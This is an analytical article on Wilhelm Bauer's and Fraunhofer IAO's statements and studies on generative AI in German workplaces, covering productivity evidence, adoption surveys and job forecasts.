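# Wilhelm Bauer on generative AI and ChatGPT in the workplace

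## Who Wilhelm Bauer is and what is on record

Wilhelm Bauer is a German mechanical engineer and one of the directors of the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering (Fraunhofer IAO) in Stuttgart. The institute belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German organisation for applied research. Its staff study how people work in offices and factories, and advise companies and public bodies on how to organise that work. Daniel Gräfe credited the institute with shaping "our" office workplaces and preparing the region's companies for change in *Fraunhofer IAO*, his Stuttgarter Zeitung account of a visit in September 2026.

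Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the institute has produced studies, guides and training courses on generative AI. Bauer's name is on several of the publications, but his own opinion of language models is much harder to find in print.

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or program code in response to a request. Earlier machine learning mostly classified things, for example by sorting photographs of machined parts into good and defective. *Generative AI*, from the sister institute Fraunhofer IOSB, makes the same distinction between classifying and generating data. ChatGPT is based on large language models, a kind of generative AI. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the trained models can summarise, structure and draft documents. Since a likely continuation of a text may be false, somebody has to check what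 the models write for office use.

Much of the institute's advice on the subject goes to the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized companies, many of them family-owned.

### Bauer's posts and the institute's interests

Bauer studied at the University of Stuttgart and earned a doctorate there with a dissertation on a system for virtual ergonomic work design. At Fraunhofer IAO he ran the work design department, then a centre for "New Work and Virtual Environments", and became deputy director. He succeeded Dieter Spath as head of the institute on 1 October 2013, at first as acting director (Fraunhofer IAO, 2013).

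| Post | Years |
|---|---|
| Director of Fraunhofer IAO | since 2013; executive director until the end of 2022 |
| Chair of the spokespersons of Fraunhofer's research centres in Heilbronn | current |
| Acting head of Fraunhofer IRB, an information centre for planning and building | current |
| Technology commissioner of the state of Baden-Württemberg | 2016–2023 |
| Chair of the Fraunhofer Group for Innovation Research | 2017–2023 |
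| Deputy head of the partner institute IAT at the University of Stuttgart | 2013–2024 |
| Managing director of Fraunhofer Italia | 2011–2024 |

Bauer has led Fraunhofer IAO since 2013, and only his executive directorship ended in 2022, according to the German short biography that the Rudolf-Diesel-Medaille (2025), a prize for innovators, published in late 2025. The English version of the institute's official biography gives the impression that he left at the end of 2022, but that is a translation error. In July 2026, *Empowering you*, the institute's description of itself, still listed him first among the five members of the management team.

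Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, has introduced Bauer as co-head of its working group on the future of work and human-machine interaction. His official biography does not list that role, and he may have given it up.

For seven years, Bauer advised a state government on technology while leading an institute that works for companies and public bodies. He also advises companies, chairs the supervisory board of Liebich & Partner in Baden-Baden and sits on the advisory boards of several medium-sized firms. These roles are normal for a Fraunhofer director, whose job is to get research into use, but they mean that the institute has something to gain from how companies answer the questions it studies.

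Fraunhofer IAO offers its customers everything from a first consultation to "AI implementation". In 2024 it announced an innovation hub on generative AI, in which companies would work through six four-week sprints between May and December, according to its magazine, *FORWARD* (2024). *Potenziale Generativer KI für den Mittelstand*, a 2023 study by Kintz, Beinhauer and colleagues at the institute, advised firms to form partnerships with large AI providers, start-ups, research institutions and consultancies. The advice may well be sound for a family firm with no AI specialists, but Fraunhofer IAO is a research institution that also consults, so it benefits when firms take it.

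The institute also works with ministries and trade unions. The economics ministry of Baden-Württemberg, whose state government Bauer advised until 2023, funded the Mittelstand study. The federal labour ministry paid for free AI workshops that institute staff held around the country, aiming to reach some 2,300 businesses. In November 2026 the institute and the service-sector union ver.di published *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026), ten theses on working conditions and AI.

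These audiences want different things. When the van stopped at Haniel, a family-owned holding company in Duisburg, 22 works council members came to the workshop. The researchers showed half of them a program that compares documents and the other half a scheduling program that helps managers find cover for absent staff. One participant could think of advantages of the scheduling program for the company but hardly any for the staff, Fraunhofer IAO reported. Another warned that AI would eliminate jobs, and the researcher Nadine Lahn asked whether the jobs would really disappear or whether people could move to more meaningful work. An institute that needs to be accepted by both managers and works councils has little to gain from announcing that AI is useless or that it will eliminate most office jobs. Its moderate forecasts could still be correct, but they need evidence from outside the institute.

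### What Bauer said about AI and work before ChatGPT

Two interviews show how Bauer thought about automation before language models were used in offices. Neither is dated, but the posts mentioned in them help indicate when they took place.

In *The Role Played by Humans Will Change Considerably*, an interview for DWIH New York, a German science office in the United States, Bauer appears as executive director of the institute and chair of the Fraunhofer Group for Innovation Research. He held both posts at the same time only from 2017 to the end of 2022. ChatGPT was public for only the last month of that period, so the interview almost certainly predates it.

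Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Wilhelm Bauer* is harder to date. The interviewers call Bauer head of the institute, which would fit any year since 2013. His examples of AI are search engines, translation tools and inspection systems that detect defective parts. ChatGPT does not come up, so the interview probably dates from before the end of 2022.

Bauer told DWIH New York that software and robots will take over more and more tasks, especially highly formalised and structured ones. He expected machines to do more of the physical labour while people increasingly design concepts and organise, control and monitor processes. In his view, robots will "take our jobs" only if companies stick with their existing structures and just keep automating them, because new jobs come only from new products and services. He thought targeted courses could help many workers move up to more demanding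 activities.

This forecast depends on companies developing something new, which is a demanding condition. By Bauer's reasoning, a company that only uses AI to make the same product in fewer hours should lose jobs. He did not estimate how many companies would develop something new, but he gave two reasons for confidence in Germany: its manufacturers know their fields of application better than almost anyone, and its employers and unions are used to negotiating change with each other.

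Bauer was blunter in a three-question interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme. He said he was "not worried that we will run out of work" because of AI, and that job profiles would change and work would become more flexible and mobile. He did not mention the condition about new products, perhaps because he took it for granted or because the format left no room for it. A reader who knows only this interview will think him more optimistic than the DWIH conversation suggests.

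Most of the interview is about skills. Drawing on a survey of companies, Bauer reported high demand for technical and digital skills but said industry knowledge was equally important, because anyone who wants to apply AI in production must understand production. He expected initiative, creativity and problem-solving to become more important, and conscientiously performing uniform routine tasks to matter less. He said companies could train their own people or hire specialists, but both approaches were reaching their limits. Companies that did train their staff preferred on-the-job courses tied to a particular task.

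Speaking about the software engineers who build self-learning systems, Bauer said the results "must always be checked for plausibility and validity". He asked for a sense of responsibility from the employees who use the systems as well. In his account, besides knowledge, these employees need room to decide and explanations of how a model works and where it makes systematic errors, so that they can change a result or challenge a decision.

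That last point applies to ChatGPT almost unchanged. In the DWIH interview, Bauer had also left concepts to people and given machines the structured and physical work, which was reasonable for factory robots and smartwatches in production control. That division of labour doesn't fit language models, because they can draft a concept paper but can't do physical work. If such models changed Bauer's mind about anything, it was probably about this.

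### What exists since 2023

Web and news searches found no direct statement by Bauer on ChatGPT or language models from 2023 onwards. The searches did not cover recorded talks, the Heilbronn press or the business daily Handelsblatt. Talks are the most likely place to find one, since Fraunhofer IAO says Bauer regularly gives keynote speeches on the future of work, digitalisation and AI. It would be surprising if he had never mentioned ChatGPT in any of them.

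The nearest thing to a statement by Bauer on generative AI is a short piece in the research organisation's magazine, Fraunhofer (2023), from the first months after ChatGPT appeared. In a series in which one Fraunhofer researcher puts a question to the next, Michael Waidner, who heads a Fraunhofer institute for IT security, asked Bauer what "New Work", a loose label for flexible, self-directed work, looks like in science. Bauer answered with hybrid working, research networks spread over many places and shared housing for visiting project teams. He wanted somewhat more latitude than labour law and collective agreements allow. He also hoped for a working environment that uses all the modern possibilities of information technology, but he did not mention AI, although the cover story of the same issue was about AI in hospitals.

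Many publications carry Bauer's name but were written by other people. The publication by Kintz and colleagues has fifteen authors, and Bauer is not among them. He is one of its four editors, with Katharina Hölzle, Oliver Riedel and Thomas Renner. The table of contents has no foreword in which an editor might have expressed a view. *Leitfaden zu Strategie und Wandel für den KI-Einsatz*, by Braun, Leuteritz and colleagues, is a guide to strategy and organisational change for companies that adopt AI. It has five authors and four editors, and Bauer is again only an editor.

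Hölzle, Riedel and Bauer edited both publications. All three belong to the institute's management team, and they are the first three names in the magazine's seven-person editorial team. Editing a publication at Fraunhofer IAO seems to go with being a director. One can infer that Bauer was content for the conclusions to appear under the institute's name, but one can't tell from a title page which of them he would defend and which he merely let pass.

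The institute usually puts forward people other than Bauer to speak about AI. When it devoted an issue of its magazine to AI at work in 2024, the long interview was with Matthias Peissner, who heads its research on human-technology interaction. Peissner is also a lead author of *Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen* (Houdeau and Peissner), a white paper for companies on the responsible use of generative AI. In November 2026 the press office of Fraunhofer IAO listed Peissner and Maximilien Kintz, the first author of the Mittelstand study, as experts for journalists with questions about AI. Bauer may be quoted so little on the subject because he helps run the institute, while colleagues who work on the systems answer journalists' questions.

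This limits what the institute's studies can prove about Bauer's own views. Words he spoke or signed are evidence of those views. A study he edited shows only what he was prepared to publish, and his colleagues' research shows only the setting in which he forms his opinions.

The institute's texts are easy to confuse with Bauer's own statements because they often sound alike. On 2 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the federal research minister visited the Future Work Lab, an exhibition and research space for industrial work that the institute runs with a sister institute in Stuttgart. In Fraunhofer IAO's *Hoher Besuch im Innovationslabor für Arbeit, Mensch und Technik* (2022), the press office wrote that many fields of activity would change, that automation would remove others partly or wholly, and that people would always be needed to use the new technology. Bauer could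 have said the same, but the press release does not quote him and lists Moritz Hämmerle as the scientific contact.

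## Productivity and the change in office tasks

Bauer's known statements since 2023 contain no productivity figure and nothing on daily office work with language models. The figure of "40% less time" was cited by his institute, which took it from another source, and not by Bauer himself.

The figure appears in the 2023 Mittelstand study by Kintz and colleagues, which Bauer co-edited. The study is the institute's most detailed account of how generative AI changes office tasks, and enough time has passed to check its forecasts.

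### How the institute questioned its experts

The economics ministry of Baden-Württemberg commissioned and paid for the study, and Fraunhofer IAO presented the results online on 19 February 2024. The main audience was medium-sized companies in the state. The institute's project page, *How large AI models are changing the world of work*, lists the focus as language and text processing, which explains why the examples come mostly from offices and hardly ever from the shop floor.

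Kintz and colleagues looked for people with experience of generative AI, and added a few who study its ethical, social and legal effects. They used the institute's contacts from research projects and commercial contracts, and approached conference speakers and people who had written earlier studies. Forty people gave interviews in July and August 2023. Sixteen came from research, ten from companies that use AI in their own work, nine from firms that develop or supply it and five from IT service firms. Interviews took about an hour by video, and interviewees could correct the notes afterwards. In September, two focus groups with twelve members in total, one technical and one from user companies, discussed the main findings and the points of disagreement. Five people took part in both stages, which makes 47 in all, although Kintz and colleagues counted 48 and the institute's magazine reported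 49.

The group of forty was unlikely to include managers who had tried ChatGPT and decided against using it. Fourteen of them worked for companies that sell AI or related services. None could report long experience, because ChatGPT had been out for little more than half a year and every application they described was still being planned, developed or piloted. The study therefore collected forecasts from well-informed people, most of whom had a stake in the subject.

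Most questions were open, but the interviewers also read out five statements with fixed answer choices. One was that generative AI would soon be widely used and bring marked changes. Of the 35 people who rated it, 32 said yes, and the other three, all researchers, said "partly". Of the 34 who rated another statement, about ways of working, 22 expected clear change and 12 expected some.

Respondents at the user companies were the most likely to expect clear change, with seven of nine expecting it, compared with four of eight at the AI suppliers. These groups are tiny, but the enthusiasm doesn't seem to have come mainly from the suppliers. A bigger weakness is that the statement about wide use combined two forecasts, so a respondent who expected every office to have ChatGPT but expected little effect from it had no good answer.

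### Four effects on tasks

Kintz and colleagues distinguished four ways in which generative AI acts on work, and gave examples of each.

| Effect | What happens to the task | Examples | Who does such work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating | The machine does it alone | Scheduling appointments, summarising a text, answering simple customer enquiries, bookkeeping and financial reports | Office assistants, IT support, customer service, financial controllers |
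| Assisting | A person does it faster or better | Writing software, searching for sources, for instance in legal work | Programmers, researchers, legal assistants |
| Enabling | It becomes possible or affordable for the first time | Videos made for one customer or product, music that adapts to its setting | Creative professions, marketing specialists |
| Creating | It exists only because of generative AI | Checking AI output, selecting and cleaning training data | Newly created roles |

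The scheme is more useful than a single percentage for "jobs at risk" because one job can contain all four kinds of change. A marketing assistant might leave the scheduling to a program, which is the only one of the four changes that looks like replacement. The assistant might also research a campaign faster with the program's help, order a separate video for each customer, and then spend an afternoon on the extra work of checking the videos for mistakes.

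Whether a program automates a task or assists with it often depends more on whether anyone checks the result than on the task itself, so some entries in the table could be classified differently. The table lists simple customer enquiries under automating, but if an employee reads each reply before it goes out, the same software is assisting.

The experts rated the potential for automating whole processes as low for the time being, because language models can produce false statements that sound right, and a company can only be sure of the results if it checks them. Their forecast still allowed for a great deal of automation within a process. The AI might do the actual task largely or even completely, while employees plan the work beforehand and check the output afterwards.

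Checking was also hard to organise, because for most applications the experts knew of no established way to evaluate the output. Translation was an exception, since developers had long used a score called BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with human ones. There was no equivalent for a draft offer or the minutes of a team meeting. The experts suggested that companies build their own test cases, ask users for ratings and record how much users correct. The amount of correction is easy to measure but hard to interpret, since staff may stop correcting drafts because the drafts have become good or because they no longer read them.

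Suppose an employee needs ten hours to write a report. If a model drafts it in a few minutes and checking the draft takes four hours, the company saves about six hours. A model that drafts twice as fast would save almost no additional time. Further savings have to come from checking faster or choosing to check less.

### The productivity figures came from elsewhere

Kintz and colleagues relied on early results from other researchers and on one company's experience. They acknowledged that they had not run their own productivity experiment.

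The economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave more than 400 professionals with university degrees short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, brief reports and delicate emails. Everyone did one task unaided. For the next one, a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, and experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts. With ChatGPT, the work took about 40% less time and the grades were about 18% higher. The experiment was well designed, but the tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes and required no knowledge of a particular customer or company. Much office writing does require such knowledge, so the same model would probably save less than 40% of the time on an ordinary working day.

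Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages among its more than 5,000 customer support agents, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. The assistant suggested replies during a chat, and the agent decided what to send. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 34% for new and less skilled agents, while the most experienced gained hardly anything. These gains came from assisting agents, although the institute's table lists customer enquiries under automating.

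The study also contains a second, unrelated figure of 14%. The head of development at an IT firm in Baden-Württemberg reported that programmers had become 14% more productive with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests program code. Kintz and colleagues did not explain how the firm had measured this. It is one manager's figure for one company, so its match with the support study's 14% doesn't confirm that study's result.

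They also cited, as a warning, an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants, some of them with GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and better. On a task that the researchers had designed to be beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. They trusted plausible output too much, even though they were highly trained and knew they were being observed. The experiment supports the experts' insistence on checking AI output, but it also raises doubt about how well people do so.

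All of these numbers come from early models, so they are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. Noy and Zhang used the ChatGPT of early 2023, and the support assistant ran on an even older generation. The finding that beginners gain the most may hold for longer, but it comes from tools that made suggestions to a person, and it may not carry over to systems that do the whole task.

### How far generative AI has spread in Germany

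The best German evidence on the use of generative AI comes from the Federal Employment Agency's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), which surveys about 15,000 establishments every year. An establishment is a single site, so a company with several branches can be counted more than once. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI*, analysed the answers from July to November 2025. Almost 25% of establishments were using generative AI, up from 5% in 2023. The 2023 figure is based on respondents' memory, since the survey first asked about the subject in 2025, but the increase would still be large if that figure were off by a few points. Only about 6% used older kinds of AI, although companies have had much longer to adopt them.

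Size makes a large difference, and so does the industry.

| Establishments | Share using generative AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1–9 employees | 21% |
| 10–49 employees | 28% |
| 50–199 employees | 38% |
| 200 or more employees | 48% |
| Information and communication | 59% |
| Finance and insurance | 50% |
| Manufacturing | 21% |
| Construction | 14% |

The 32 experts were mostly right about use. A fivefold increase in two years is fast, and establishments with generative AI employ almost 40% of German workers covered by social insurance. Not all of these workers use it, but some employees use AI without their employer's knowledge, so Friedrich and Kagerl regard their figure as a lower limit for use at work. They cite a separate estimate that 31% of employees in Germany used AI for their jobs in 2025. Still, three years after ChatGPT appeared, two thirds of establishments neither used generative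 AI nor planned to.

The forecast of marked change is harder to confirm. Among the establishments that used generative AI, 90% had staff working with publicly available tools, 16% had bought models and trained them further on their own data, and 6% had developed their own. Only 45% had spent any money on the technology in the previous financial year. A firm that pays nothing for a tool has probably not reorganized its work around it, though a few employees may save a lot of time.

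Kintz and colleagues expected generative AI to arrive as an assistant inside standard office software, where it would make work more efficient without giving any company an advantage over competitors who had bought the same software. Office programs now come with chat assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, according to a white paper published by acatech, the German academy of science and engineering. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, a study by Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues at Fraunhofer IAO (2026), examined how useful employees find Copilot and whether they accept it, which is a different question from how much more they get done.

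In the surveys behind *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a discussion paper from Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, three quarters of the managers and two thirds of the works council members saw higher productivity from AI. Companies mainly wanted to improve their products, make fewer mistakes and reduce overtime and work pressure. The agreement between the two groups is the most convincing part, because works councils have little reason to exaggerate the benefits of a technology that worries many of their members. However, the figures reflect the respondents' impressions rather than measured productivity, and the question covered AI in general, not generative AI specifically.

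The employers' side has published more positive results. *Neue AI@Work Umfrageergebnisse zeigen* (2026), a press release of 23 November from ifaa, an institute for applied work science, reported higher productivity, faster decisions and less strain on employees. Respondents answered for the one AI application that had benefited their company most. Their answers are useful for finding good examples but are a poor measure of AI's average effect, because they leave out failed pilots.

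### An estimate for manufacturing

Katharina Hölzle, who runs the institute with Bauer and others, presented figures for German manufacturing at the Federal Chancellery on 14 May 2024. According to her slides, *KI trifft Realität* (Hölzle, 2024), generative AI could raise the industry's gross value added by €56 billion, or 7.8%. Gross value added is what an industry produces minus the materials and services it buys in. The potential for the entire economy was €330 billion. Productivity in manufacturing could grow by as much as 1.3% a year at the peak.

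Hölzle's numbers come from the consultancy IW Consult, as the slides make clear, and describe potential gains. If working hours stayed the same, manufacturers would need almost six years at the peak rate to gain 7.8%, and the rate would not stay at its peak for that long. Forecasts for entire economies are mostly lower. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and the OECD expects between 0.25 and 0.6 points for Germany and the United States. An industry can do better than the average, but manufacturing started slowly. In the IAB survey, 21% of manufacturing establishments used generative AI in 2025, a slightly smaller share than in the economy as a whole.

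In a slide presentation to the Chancellery, Hölzle described the use of AI in German companies as low and its adoption as delayed despite high potential. She also cited a 2023 survey in which barely one in five people had used an AI system for work, mostly for simple tasks.

### Whether checking still limits automation

Programming is the best test of the experts' main argument against full automation, because AI has gone further there than in other office work. In 2023, the people Kintz and colleagues interviewed named code generation as a use but did not describe it in detail. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out many steps by themselves, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 14% gain from suggested lines of code dates from before such agents were in use.

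*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, published by He and colleagues in July 2026, is a study of 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that the firm later had to undo did not rise, which is good evidence against the fear that faster work must be sloppier, although this measure misses mistakes that nobody has noticed. The study is weaker evidence for doubled productivity, because developers told to double their output have an incentive to split their work into smaller proposals.

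The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. Before a release, people have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fit it into the product. If coding made up 36% of all this work and nothing else became faster, coding at 2.8 times the old speed would yield about 1.3 times as many releases. This calculation is crude, because 180% is the upper end of the range and activity is not the same as speed, but it shows how a large gain in one task can lead to only a modest gain in finished products.

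Checking may be the bottleneck, but the flat downloads suggest that demand could be too. People may not have wanted that much more software. The experts of 2023 were right that checking is a limit, but they probably overstated its importance and said almost nothing about whether customers would want the additional output.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so a company can check a sample of their work instead of all of it. But they also produce more at once. A person who reviews a day's work by an agent has far more to read than one who reviews a paragraph, and knows less about how it was produced. Programmers can leave part of the checking to automatic tests, which run the code and report what fails. No such test exists for a letter to an angry customer or an assessment of a supplier, so some office work may be harder to automate than programming, even though it looks easier.

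Kintz and colleagues' criterion for individual applications handles this better than their general forecast. They advised companies to ask how much harm a wrong result would do and whether a person would always check it. A firm can reasonably stop checking the minutes of internal meetings today and accept an occasional mistake. The institute's table also lists financial reports under automating, next to scheduling, but a managing director is responsible for the accounts however rarely the model is wrong, and will want an accountant to have read them.

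## Which jobs shrink, change or grow

Before ChatGPT's release, Bauer told Plattform Lernende Systeme that he did not fear a shortage of work, and he told DWIH New York that new jobs would come only from new products and services. He has made no known statement since then about job losses, new jobs or the shortage of skilled workers.

After ChatGPT appeared, the expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme published *Mit KI Fachkräftebasis sichern* (2024), a white paper on using AI to secure the supply of skilled workers. It warns that the shortage of such workers will get worse as the baby boomers retire. Bauer has co-headed one of the network's working groups, but the paper doesn't necessarily reflect his views.

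His colleagues at Fraunhofer IAO have been less reticent. In 2023 they published two sets of employment forecasts, which don't always agree.

### Fifty occupations for a newspaper

In 2023, ten researchers at the institute judged how 50 occupations would fare over the next five years. Martin Braun, who studies work, led the team. They did the study for *Aufbruch in eine neue Zeit*, a Handelsblatt special issue on AI dated 30 June 2023. Bauer is not in the issue's index of names. The institute's catalogue lists the study as *Einfluss der künstlichen Intelligenz auf Arbeitstätigkeiten und Berufsbilder* (2023) and describes the forecasts as qualitative. The forecasts cover all kinds of AI, including robots and image recognition.

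The team gave each occupation one or two stars for how much it would change and one or two for its growth potential. Braun said the team limited itself to these two questions because forecasts in such a fast-moving field are always uncertain.

| | Two stars for growth | One star for growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Large change** | 19 occupations, including software developers, graphic designers, recruiters and managers | 15 occupations, including customer service staff, translators, auditors and doctors |
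| **Small change** | 4 occupations: drivers, travel agents, journalists and photographers | 12 occupations, including administrative clerks, teachers, cooks and judges |

According to Handelsblatt, one star for growth means that employers will tend to need fewer workers than today. By that reading, 27 of the 50 occupations would shrink. That is probably too gloomy, because there was no star rating for "about the same" and stable occupations had to be given another rating. The 27 are listed under the heading "low growth potential", and the entry on farmers says only that AI will not increase their small share of employment. Cooks got one star although the researchers thought AI would hardly affect cooking. The researchers predicted outright that numbers would fall only for editors.

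Other ratings are hard to understand under any interpretation of the stars. The team expected robots to take over much of the repetitive work of warehouse order pickers, yet gave the job two stars for growth. It expected little change for photographers, although according to their entry, generative AI will revolutionise image design. Braun's example of a changing job was a tax office clerk who no longer checks returns and instead visits businesses for audits and deals with disputes. But the team put administrative clerks in the group with small change because it expected strict data protection rules to delay digitisation.

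The team expected AI to write more of the standard code while software developers spent more time on design and testing, and predicted that demand for software experts would stay high. In *Mit KI-Magie gegen den Fachkräftemangel?*, the sociologist Pfeiffer (2026) remarked, without giving figures, that junior developers suddenly look for jobs in vain. Both could be right if companies still want experienced people to design and check software but no longer need beginners to write the simple parts. The five-year forecast runs until 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong.

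Britta Matthes, who leads a research group on occupations at the IAB, was sceptical of such forecasts from the start. She told Handelsblatt that technology replaces activities, not occupations, and that companies often don't use what is technically possible. At one large company she had seen expensive self-driving forklifts standing unused, perhaps because the staff were afraid of them. Her point about activities still holds, but the forklift example applies less well to language models, which cost little to try and which some office workers use without waiting for their employer's permission.

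### What the Mittelstand study expected

In the 2023 Mittelstand study, Kintz and colleagues asked interviewees whether generative AI would affect the total number of jobs. Of the 35 who answered, 18 expected no net effect, ten expected a loss and seven a gain. Four of the five respondents from IT service firms expected a loss. Among the other respondents, six expected a loss and seven a gain. People who sell programming and IT support may see the effects of AI earlier than others, but five respondents are far too few to show this.

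The interviewees from companies that use AI also estimated how the total hours of human work needed would change by 2030. They expected a comparatively steep fall for auxiliary workers, for example in secretarial offices. They expected a rise for technicians and skilled workers, because introducing the technology would require specialist knowledge. They thought commercial services, retail and tourism would have larger cuts than most other industries.

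The respondents thought academics and managers would lose nothing. Academics would apply their creativity and methods to new fields, and managers would spend less time on supervision and more on motivating people and on strategy. These reasons show that academics and managers can adapt, but not that anyone will pay for more of their work. Most of the respondents were presumably academics or managers, and may have found it easier to imagine new tasks for people like themselves than for secretaries.

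They also thought that younger colleagues would gain an advantage, since AI helps inexperienced people most and makes long experience less valuable. That may be true of beginners who already have a job, but this advantage gives a company no reason to hire beginners if AI can do their tasks. Pfeiffer's junior developers may be an early sign of this.

The two forecasts differ on creative work. Braun's team had given graphic designers and marketing experts two stars for growth, and Handelsblatt supported this with the example of Mutabor, a design agency with 165 employees that was looking for specialists in writing instructions for AI. The experts whom Kintz and colleagues interviewed that summer thought agency jobs might be at risk in the long run, because clients could use AI to do the work themselves. The forecasts could both be right if designers move from agencies to their clients, but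 neither team suggested this.

Kintz and colleagues also contradict themselves about academics. They reported that this group would lose no work, then wrote that Baden-Württemberg would suffer more than average from the predicted decline because so many people there work in science, technology and other academic occupations. In the same passage, they admit that their estimates do not rest on extensive studies and are therefore very uncertain.

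The study lists seven new roles to offset the losses, including a scout for AI tools, a compliance officer and an ethics officer. A family firm with 80 employees is more likely to give these duties to people it already has than to hire seven new ones.

The most believable forecast is that the job of a clerk who handles invoices, orders and purchasing would remain but get harder. The clerk would need at least as much expertise as before to judge whether the AI's results are correct, and would have to communicate more with other departments. Kintz and colleagues adapted this job profile from a 2021 publication by Elisabeth André and Bauer on AI skills in clerical and production work. The expected changes, however, come from Bauer's colleagues, who stressed that they were only an illustration.

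### The argument for optimism

Most of the interviewees saw no immediate danger of drastic job losses. Their argument, pieced together from the study, is that machines take over dull and repetitive tasks, which gives people time for more valuable work. They expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys, as earlier technologies such as the steam engine and the mechanical loom did. They also argue that because Germany is short of skilled workers, higher productivity fills gaps instead of putting people out of work.

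The claim about repetitive tasks is too narrow, because the same experts said AI could take over many activities in writing and programming, which are not mere routine, and that jobs could disappear there. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an IAB research report, Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025) cite a measure of the share of employees who work in occupations where technology could do at least 70% of the tasks. That share rose from 34% in 2019 to 38% in 2022. Replaceable tasks are still most common in less skilled occupations, but their share grew fastest in the most highly qualified ones. The measure shows what is technically possible and, as Matthes pointed out, companies actually do less than that.

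Whether people get better work in the time they gain depends on their employer. Suppose a clerk works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them drafting letters and reports. If AI saves 40% of the drafting time, as in the writing experiment that the study cited, the clerk can do the same job in 36 hours. Ten such clerks would then need 360 hours instead of 400, and nine people could do the work. To keep all ten busy with the same kind of work, the department's output would have to grow by about 11%.

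That growth won't come by itself. A purchasing department doesn't get 11% more orders just because they are cheaper to process. The number of orders depends on how much the company sells, and clerks' wages are only a small part of the price of a machine or a car. The company can give the clerks other work, such as looking for better suppliers, or it can leave a post empty when one of the ten retires, which removes a job without dismissing anyone.

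A small firm with two clerks saves eight hours a week, so it still needs both. Job losses should therefore appear first in large departments, and as vacancies that employers leave unfilled.

The required growth also rises faster than the saving. If AI saves 10% of all working hours, output has to grow by 11%. If it saves a quarter, output has to grow by a third, and if it saves half, output has to double. Moderate forecasts from 2023 assumed tools that helped with part of a job, so they are less reassuring for systems that can do most of it.

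Kintz and colleagues wrote that higher productivity need not reduce employment, because a company can invest the savings in growth. They expected job losses mainly where AI has a strong effect and management prefers to cut costs. So the prediction that people will get better work is a hope about what managers will decide, although the experts presented it as an effect of the technology.

### The IAB scenario and the lesson of past technologies

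Zika and colleagues made the most detailed estimate for Germany. They compared two projections over 15 years, one that continues existing trends and one in which companies adopt AI much more widely. By the end of the second projection, wider adoption has created about 790,000 jobs and eliminated about the same number, so about 1.6 million jobs are affected, in a country with about 46 million people in work. Economic growth is on average 0.8 percentage points a year higher than in the first projection.

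The balance is not even throughout.

| Time since the start | Jobs compared with the projection without additional AI |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 50,000 more |
| 5 years | almost 100,000 fewer |
| 10 years | about 80,000 fewer |
| 15 years | about the same |

At first companies need people to build data centres, prepare data and develop models. Then efficiency gains reduce the need for labour, and new business models make up for this only towards the end. After 15 years, IT and information services have about 110,000 more workers than without the additional AI. Business support services, which include call centres and secretarial services, have about 120,000 fewer. This matches the Mittelstand study's forecast for secretaries and the forecast by Braun's team, who gave customer service staff one star for growth and expected companies to keep human contact mainly for expensive goods.

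The IAB scenario and the Mittelstand study disagree about academics. Zika and colleagues expect long-run demand to fall most for "experts", the German classification's term for people in the most complex jobs, many of whom have degrees. They expect auxiliary and skilled workers to be less affected. If they are right, the warning about Baden-Württemberg was more accurate than the reassurance about academics a few pages earlier.

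The even balance after 15 years depends mainly on the assumption that new business models and better products will raise demand by up to 25% in the industries that adopt AI fastest. Without these models and products, Zika and colleagues write, the effect on jobs would be clearly more negative throughout. Bauer named the same condition in his interview with DWIH New York. The scenario puts a rough figure on it, and 25% more demand is a lot for German companies to achieve.

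Zika and colleagues explain that they chose their assumptions with the pattern of the loom in mind, in which companies rarely replace all the work that technology could do and total employment often rises. The scenario therefore can't be used as evidence that AI will follow that pattern. In *KI verändert den Arbeitsmarkt*, Fiedler (2026) described for the trade press a Bertelsmann Stiftung analysis that refers to a scenario with the same 790,000 jobs gained and lost. That scenario is almost certainly the IAB's, so it shouldn't be counted as a second estimate.

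In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that machines could take over 47% of American jobs within one or two decades, but no such loss has followed. Earlier IAB research found that German occupations with many replaceable tasks had grown more slowly but had not shrunk. Pfeiffer says that industrial jobs now disappear mainly because companies move production elsewhere, not because of robots.

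But looms and steam engines couldn't write, calculate or plan, and much of the new employment was in that kind of work. Language models can do a growing part of it. People may again find new work that machines can't do, but the history of the loom doesn't show what that work would be.

The scenario's timeline also looks too slow. Zika and colleagues allow for productivity gains of at most 20% over 15 years, even in the fastest industries, and expect changes on this scale to become visible only after about ten years. Yet in the study that Kintz and colleagues cited, customer support agents were already 14% more productive with a tool from before ChatGPT. That study covered one occupation rather than a whole industry, but the models have improved greatly since then and a quarter of German establishments have started to use them. The dip the scenario shows after five years could well come sooner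 and be deeper.

### AI as a cure for the labour shortage

Germany's ageing population is the best reason to expect that lost office jobs will do limited harm. Even without additional AI, the project behind the IAB scenario forecasts 0.9 million fewer people in work in 2040 than in 2023, mainly because many will retire. A company that needs nine clerks instead of ten may just have one fewer hard-to-fill vacancy.

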